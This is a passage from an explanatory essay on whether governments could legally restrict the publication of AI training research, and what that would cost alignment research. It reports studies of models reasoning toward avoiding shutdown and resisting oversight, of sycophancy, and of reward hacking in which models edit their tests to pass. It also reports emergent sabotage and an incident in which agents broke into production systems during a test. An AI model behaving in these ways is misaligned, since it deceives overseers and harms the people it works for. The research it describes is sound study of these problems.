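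Scher expects a criminal ban to have a large effect anyway. He guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The nuclear case gives this some support, since rare prosecutions seem to have deterred people for decades. But cryptographers thought the rules against them were illegitimate and openly looked for ways around them. Many AI researchers would probably react the same way to a ban on publishing ordinary training methods, at least until they accepted that the danger was real.

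### Prior restraint

A government order that forbids publication is a *prior restraint*, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

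Mark and Scher conclude that a classification scheme for AI research would have to pass this test once the government enforced it against a publisher. That would be hard for a dataset of agent trajectories, because the government would have to show that somebody would download the files, train a capable enough model on them and then cause a disaster with it. Each step depends on the choices of people the government can't identify beforehand, so the damage is neither direct nor certain.

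The judge who issued the order against *The Progressive* thought a standard of this kind had been met, but the government could point to what hydrogen bombs do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had so far been no comparable demonstration of what AI can do. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face's production systems during a test. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national control of AI, mainly blames the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Whoever is to blame, the incident is evidence that agents can do damage, but a court would still want evidence about the particular publication.

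A government could instead require a licence before release. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, a judge can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for releasing models could meet these conditions. If a scheme for research papers followed MIRI's draft, its standards would probably not be clear enough, because the draft gives no criterion for separating banned research from research that is only monitored.

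They also find some support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a law that barred a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to groups the government had listed as terrorist organisations, and it did not require the government to prove that an attack was near. But the law covered help given to listed groups or coordinated with them, and it left people free to publish their own views. The case therefore better supports a ban on training a named foreign organisation in AI methods than a ban on posting those methods for everyone.

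*Freedom First*, by the libertarian campaign group The Advocates, opposes even licensing of AI development, arguing that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defamation can deal with harm after it happens. This argument is weak for harms that nobody can undo, and courts do allow some licensing. The group has a much stronger case against a ban on publishing research, because courts already presume against such bans.

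Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the page that presents the MIRI paper, describes its analysis as a starting point, done outside the supervising team's expertise. The abstract on that page is also more cautious than the paper, using "may" instead of "likely" when describing whether the First Amendment gives training algorithms some protection.

Even constitutional restrictions would need an Act of Congress, because no agency now has the power to classify privately produced AI research. An agency's rules would then go through up to 90 days of White House review, typically up to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. These steps could take 240 days in total, not counting the time to write the rules and answer the comments. By comparison, outsiders took about ten weeks to publish a larger set of training problems than the one DeepSeek had withheld.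 Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from most of the review and comment steps.

A public trial over a leaked secret can reveal more of it, so officials often settle such cases quietly. That risk would be a particular problem with a training method, because a prosecutor might have to explain the method to a jury.

### Code and data as speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which people can't read and which only instruct a machine. On this view, the government could restrict the release of weights much more easily than the release of the methods that produce them. Not everyone agrees about weights. In *ai and the first amendment*, a discussion hosted by a16z, an investment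 firm with stakes in AI companies, appellate lawyers consider whether a developer's design choices could count as expression.

Datasets probably get some protection too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records of what doctors prescribed, and treated passing on information as speech. An agent's trajectory is readable text that a human chose to collect and publish. A judge might still be less protective of 100,000 trajectories that hardly anyone will read and that people download only to train models.

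The First Amendment allows some restrictions on the speech it protects. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech. It still upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting the program, because the law behind the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Judges have since used similar reasoning to uphold limits on nuclear-reactor simulation software and on files for making untraceable guns.

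The government could use this argument against training code or ready-made environments, which do something when run. It works less well against a paper, because the government would be restricting the paper for its ideas. But a law that restricted only the code would not delay outsiders for long. DeepSeek released R1 without any training code, and Hugging Face added GRPO to its public library within about a week.

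### What export controls leave out

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods, but the main regulations exclude anything already published. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says in *§ 734.7 Published* that information counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. It can be made available through subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences or public websites. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. A developer may therefore need a licence to email a secret training method to a colleague in Beijing, but not to post it on a public website.

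This exclusion is a regulation, so the government could narrow it, and it has done so before. Guidance on published information in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) did not apply to encryption software that had come off the weapons list. The current rule also makes an exception for gun designs posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer or machine tool. A similar exception for AI might cover training code and datasets that people can use without understanding them. That would raise Bernstein's argument again, and this time the courts might have to settle it.

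Governments can also restrict publication through conditions on research funding. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes a question from a researcher whose Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. The answer is that publishing without clearance would not break the export rules but could bring penalties under other laws. Funding conditions work for science that the government pays for, as the pause in flu funding showed, but private companies pay for most of the research on frontier AI training.

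Recent controls on AI have not restricted publication. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The next administration cancelled it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

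Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the order unprecedented because it treated letting someone use a model as an export. The order took effect within hours, faster than any classification scheme of the kind Mark and Scher describe could. But it concerned a product that Anthropic had kept under its own control. The same regulations would not have covered a paper explaining how to train a similar model, because of the published-information rule.

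The encryption lawsuits settled less about published code than either Bernstein's supporters or Hoefer (2026) claim, because the government relaxed its rules before the Supreme Court could hear a case. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer, by contrast with Bernstein's supporters, takes the cases to have settled that the government can control code even when it has no physical form. He is right about non-public code, which the government still controls.

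### Europe and China

European law protects scientific research and free expression but allows more restrictions than American law does. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints closely but does not presume they are unlawful, and governments can defend a proportionate limit on national security grounds. The European Union's export rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, much as the American rules do.

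The dispute over Fouchier's bird flu paper showed how narrow these exemptions can be. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, partly because the work had a practical aim and so wasn't basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. On the 2013 court's reasoning, a European laboratory might need a licence to submit a paper on an AI method if the EU added the method to its control list.

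China's constitution mentions freedom of research, but courts don't strike down laws for violating it. The state secrets law covers science and technology, and a researcher has little chance of challenging an official who classifies a result. China also requires licences to export listed technologies, and in 2020 it added to the list the kind of recommendation algorithm that apps such as TikTok use. *Sovereign by necessity* warns that Beijing could restrict future generations of Chinese models. Beijing has so far let DeepSeek and others publish detailed recipes, but it could probably stop them with far less legal difficulty than Washington would face in stopping Ai2.

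## What would restriction cost alignment research and reproducibility?

If Washington did stop Ai2 from publishing, researchers who study why models misbehave would also lose access to its future work. *Alignment* research aims to make models do what people intend. Anyone with access to a finished model can test it, but researchers usually need more to learn where a behaviour came from, including earlier copies of the model, its training data, the code for the later training stages, and environments for retraining it. Few developers publish all of these. The website version of Article VIII would restrict new training methods and might also restrict some data and environments.

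### Earlier copies of a model

Ai2 released checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) from every stage of Olmo 3, including many from within the RL stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to test an old argument in AI safety that an agent with almost any goal will find it useful to avoid shutdown, gather resources and resist oversight. If the argument is right, RL might strengthen these tendencies, because it rewards success. The researchers gave each checkpoint the same 76 tasks, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed such reasoning.

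After SFT, 25% of the answers did. The share rose to 38% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. It peaked at 46% after 200 steps of RL, then fell to 12% by the end. Someone who had only the SFT version and the final model would have seen the rate halve but missed the peak. A developer who stopped the RL at step 200 would have released a much worse model by this measure.

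The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at that point, compared with 88% for the final model. The overall fall is more certain, because only the SFT version gave such an answer on thirteen tasks, while only the final model did on three. The answers are only text about imagined situations, so they don't show what the model would do as an agent.

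Checkpoints also let researchers test common beliefs about what causes a model's behavior. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so many researchers blame preference training for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint after each training stage. They made nine comparisons using three tests of sycophancy. After SFT, the models scored at least 85% as high as the finished versions. Preference training raised scores in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

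An exception in their results was a test of whether the model echoes the user's opinions, where Olmo 3 went from 81.8% after preference training to 93.5% after the final RL stage. Still, a developer who followed the usual explanation and cleaned up only the preference data would probably have left most of the sycophancy in place. Researchers could not have learned this from the finished weights alone.

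A series of checkpoints shows when a behaviour appeared but usually not why. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints and reports that DPO increased the share of unsafe answers in both the ordinary assistant and the reasoning model. Each stage used different data and a different method, so either could be responsible. To find out which, researchers have to change the data and train the model again.

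### Tracing a behaviour to its data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The SFT version almost never did this, so the fault had to come from DPO. Ordinary safety tests tend to miss it because they present the harmful request by itself.

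Ai2 had published the 378,341 preference pairs it used for DPO. Its pipeline had collected answers from 20 different models, had GPT-4o grade them, and paired the best answer to each question with a random other one. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri fed both answers of each pair into the SFT version and recorded the model's internal activity, a list of thousands of numbers, averaged over each answer. They subtracted the list for the rejected answer from the list for the preferred one. The difference, $v_d$, is roughly the direction in which the pair $d$ pushes the model. They made a second list, $v_b$, from 150 cases of the bad behaviour by subtracting the activity for a refusal from the activity for a harmful answer. They then ranked every pair by how closely the two directions agree:

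$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\|v_b\|\,\|v_d\|}$$

Suppose each list has only two numbers and $v_b$ is (3, 4). A pair whose $v_d$ is (6, 8) points the same way and scores 1. A pair with (4, −3) is unrelated and scores 0, and one with (−3, −4) works against the behaviour and scores −1. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with the answer that complied with a harmful request marked as preferred and the refusal marked as rejected.

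Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the DPO stage from Ai2's SFT checkpoint:

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers to requests with an added instruction (%) | Primary-school mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 72.5 |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7 | 72.0 |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9 | 72.9 |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7 | 68.2 |
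| Remove all pairs from four suspect source models | 1.2 | 74.2 |

Removing about 8% of the data cut the fault by 63% and left the mathematics score unchanged. The comparison with random removal makes this good evidence that the removed data helped cause the fault. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing.

This experiment required the SFT checkpoint, the preference data and the post-training code. Xiao and Aranguri call Olmo the only recent, competitive open family whose developer releases all three. That may be slightly too strong, since Yang, Zehr and colleagues found public checkpoints and post-training data for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. Most developers of open-weight models, however, publish neither the SFT checkpoint nor the post-training data, so outsiders cannot run the same check on their models.

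### Environments that let a model cheat

Researchers study reward hacking by training models in environments with deliberate loopholes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a public environment built on the number game that TinyZero used. The model writes a solution but can also edit the file that tests it. The environment records both whether the tests passed and whether the arithmetic was right, so any attempt that passes with wrong arithmetic counts as a cheat.

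Researchers used this environment to show that models can learn to cheat by imitation. When as little as 1% of the examples in a distillation dataset contained cheating, the cheating returned and increased during later RL. At that rate, 1,000 such examples would be enough to contaminate a dataset the size of OpenThoughts-Agent, though the threshold may differ for larger models and other tasks.

The same environment helped them test a remedy. During training, they told the model about the loophole and how to use it, and they removed this text afterwards. Two Qwen models then almost stopped cheating, apparently because they had learned to cheat only when told about the loophole.

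Another remedy failed a similar test. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 programming puzzles from a public benchmark and changed the tests to expect wrong answers, so a model could pass only by cheating. Before RL, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would stop a model that learned to cheat from behaving badly in other ways, but it did not. They repeated the RL four or five times for each condition because results can vary a lot between runs.

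Without an exemption for research, a ban on publishing training environments would cover all of this work.

### What a second team needs

Scientists can check each other's work by *reproducing* a result, which means repeating the same procedure on the same materials, or by *replicating* it, which means testing the same claim with new materials. To reproduce a training experiment, a team needs the starting weights, the data, the code and settings, the environments, the model that judged the answers, and enough computing power for several runs. Most of the studies above used a closed OpenAI model as the judge, so if OpenAI withdraws that model, nobody will be able to repeat the scoring exactly.

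Replication needs less, but it can leave a disagreement unresolved. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Claude model which learned to cheat in its production coding environments also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor those environments. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, describe their own test and one by the UK's AI Security Institute, both on open-weight models:

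| Team | Models | Environments | Taught the cheats beforehand? | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Its own production environments | Yes | Strong and consistent |
| AI Security Institute | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Programming puzzles with three loopholes | Yes | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Varied coding tasks with many loopholes | No | Almost none |

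The models learned to cheat in all three cases, but the models, environments and preparation all differ, so nobody can tell which difference matters. Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations, including that their training was too weak or that their models had learned specific tricks without a general change of character. If Anthropic released the environments, another team could train GPT-OSS in them and rule out at least one of these explanations.

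The outside tests also have gaps. Yudelson and Ivanov released their trained models but share the full environment code only on request. A reader commenting on their work said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If this unconfirmed claim is true, the published record makes the effect look more common than it is.

When only the developer can check a result, outsiders have to trust the developer, even when the result would guide policy. For example, a government that adopted Pachocki's limits on log-perplexity would depend on OpenAI for the figures on OpenAI's models. When outsiders can check results, they do find problems, such as the software-repair score that Raoof and colleagues could not reproduce.

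### Who would keep access under a licence

A government could let safety researchers apply for a licence to use restricted material. The large AI companies would presumably get licences easily, since they already have most of the material, and so would government institutes. Universities would be in a weaker position, because they now depend heavily on what companies release. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) estimated that academic laboratories produced about 65% of large-scale machine-learning models in the early 2010s and only about 10% in the early 2020s. Academics turned to studying models that others had built. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS conference papers studying BERT and its variants rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

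A licence that forbade publication would suit academics badly. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a closed research space where outsiders could work with a company's private material. It notes that academics, including doctoral students, want to publish. Without them, mostly independent researchers would remain, a much smaller group.

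Many of the studies above also came from small teams. Xiao did his at the California Institute of Technology with support from a mentoring programme, and Yudelson and Ivanov did theirs on a fellowship. A licence application could easily take more of their time than the $30 ranking did. Alparslan's study used only a small public model, but an American licensing office might well hesitate because Alparslan works for ASELSAN, a Turkish defence company.

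Small countries would mostly need someone else's permission. Under MIRI's draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would approve large training runs anywhere, so Swiss researchers would need two foreign governments' consent to train a successor to Apertus. Access to a company's models can also end suddenly, as it did in June 2026 for all users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

Exempting small models would avoid some of these problems, because most of the studies described here used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are unlikely to make dangerous agents. But a method or dataset for an 8-billion-parameter model usually works on a larger one too, as Raoof and colleagues showed when they scaled up their agent data. Results from small models may also not carry over to large ones, so safety researchers would want access to both.

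Besiroglu and colleagues recommend public computing for safety and interpretability research, along with structured access and outside audits. Structured access could support some of this work. For example, a developer could run the training code on its own machines with researchers' changes to the data and return the retrained model's answers. Xiao and Aranguri's method would also need the model's internal activity for hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers would also have to trust that the developer had run the experiment as they asked.

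### The case for keeping some of it private

Supporters of restriction answer that alignment research often makes models more capable. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to get models to do what people want. It also turned language models into useful chatbots, and the money from chatbots paid for much more AI development. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, reviewed the arguments in 2023 and still defended the work. The dispute depends largely on how soon companies would have found something similar by themselves, which nobody can test.

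MIRI acted on this worry in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction to the risks of openness that it had seen.

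Soares mainly argues that nobody can tell in advance which insights will help capabilities. He says alignment theory might turn out like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding error in a calculation and makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the calculation. In that case, MIRI should share it widely. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, though the people who developed machine learning relied on it throughout. Publishing it might then speed up the systems MIRI feared. Finding out which comparison fits could take years, so he wanted long delays.

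He also had a practical reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they held back from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in sessions they knew would stay private. MIRI expected the policy to bring fewer recruits, less feedback from outsiders and more difficulty raising money.

In 2020 MIRI said that the research it had been keeping secret had largely failed, and in 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication. Other researchers could learn little from the failed research because MIRI had published few of the details. This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since research on hard problems also fails when it is done openly.

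Interpretability raises the same problem more directly, because understanding how models work may show people how to build better ones. In 2023 Soares supported interpretability research but argued that researchers should keep it private once it could significantly advance capabilities. Some evidence supports his worry. In 2022 the designers of H3, an alternative to the Transformer, tested it on a task modelled on a mechanism that interpretability researchers had found inside Transformers. Mamba, a later design in the same line, is now part of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, though it is hard to say how much interpretability contributed.

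But safety researchers also depend on published interpretability work. Xiao and Aranguri looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a behaviour, as did Yang, Zehr and colleagues. Both teams took the idea from earlier public papers. If the researchers who first found such directions had not published, these studies might not exist.

### Safety research that companies keep to themselves

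Secrecy already does some of this harm without any law restricting publication. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), an essay by a participant in a safety research fellowship, collects accounts from current and former staff of the main AI companies. Its author is confident that companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why.

Accounts of how much safety research AI companies publish don't fully agree. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research on the worst risks, but his former colleague Steven Adler said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to them. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative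 AI. Anthropic staff said they were generally free to publish but limited by the time it takes to write a paper. These are a few individual accounts, and company policies may have changed since.

Many of the reasons for not publishing are ordinary. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and an engineering fix may not seem worth one. Other reasons are responsible, such as not explaining how to break the safeguards of a model that people already use. The essay also suggests motives that serve only the company. A company may want a reputation as the only safe supplier, may not want to admit to a known problem it hasn't solved, or may be reluctant to publish a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use itself. The essay reports accounts that fit some of these motives but no proof that they explain much.

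Companies also have a motive to withhold safety work that improves their products. A reader commenting on the essay gave the example of *scalable oversight*, using AI to help people supervise systems whose work they can't easily check. A tool that finds errors in an agent's code can make the agent safer and also supply the reward for training a better one. The same reader thought such work made up a large share of the companies' safety research and that the companies would probably not publish it by default.

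Companies could share this work with each other without making it public. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. From what is public, the agreement doesn't appear to cover remedies for them, and even if it did, it wouldn't help universities.

A legal restriction would probably make this secrecy harder to challenge. A company that hides an embarrassing result now has to defend the choice or hope that nobody asks. If the law restricted research on training, the company could say that the result revealed a controlled method, and outsiders could not check the claim.

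### Can a rule separate safety methods from capability methods?

Xiao and Aranguri's ranking method is a good test of whether a workable line exists, because it can serve either purpose. They used it to find the examples that taught a model to comply with harmful requests. If someone replaced their 150 harmful cases with 150 good solutions to mathematics problems, the same program would find the examples that best teach mathematics, and a developer could train on more of those. Other researchers had already built a method called LESS to choose the best training data for a particular skill. Xiao and Aranguri adapted it to look for harm and tested it as a rival to their own method.

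A rule based on the researchers' purpose would allow a paper about harm and forbid a paper about mathematics, even though both contain nearly the same code. Readers could take the code from the permitted paper and change the examples.

A regulator could look at measured results instead. Removing the top-ranked pairs barely changed the model's mathematics score or its ability to follow instructions, so Xiao and Aranguri's paper would pass. But they also report that their ranking costs less than a tenth as much as LESS. The website version of Article VIII covers improvements that make AI more efficient to develop, and a cheaper way to choose training data might count. The paper version requires a dramatic saving in computing, and a few hundred dollars is far less than that.

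The preference data would be harder to approve for release because it improves capabilities. Training on it raised Olmo 2's score on the primary-school mathematics test from 53.8% to 72.5%. The data also contained wrong labels. A rule that kept such data private would have prevented Xiao and Aranguri from finding them, and Ai2 might have gone on using them.

The regulator could also allow researchers to publish a finding but not the method or data behind it. This would work fairly well for some safety research. Yang, Zehr and colleagues could report that sycophancy mostly appears before preference training without giving anyone much help in building a better model. It would work less well for Xiao and Aranguri. They could still warn that preference pairs from certain models teach harmful compliance, but a developer with a different dataset would need their ranking method to find its own bad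 examples.
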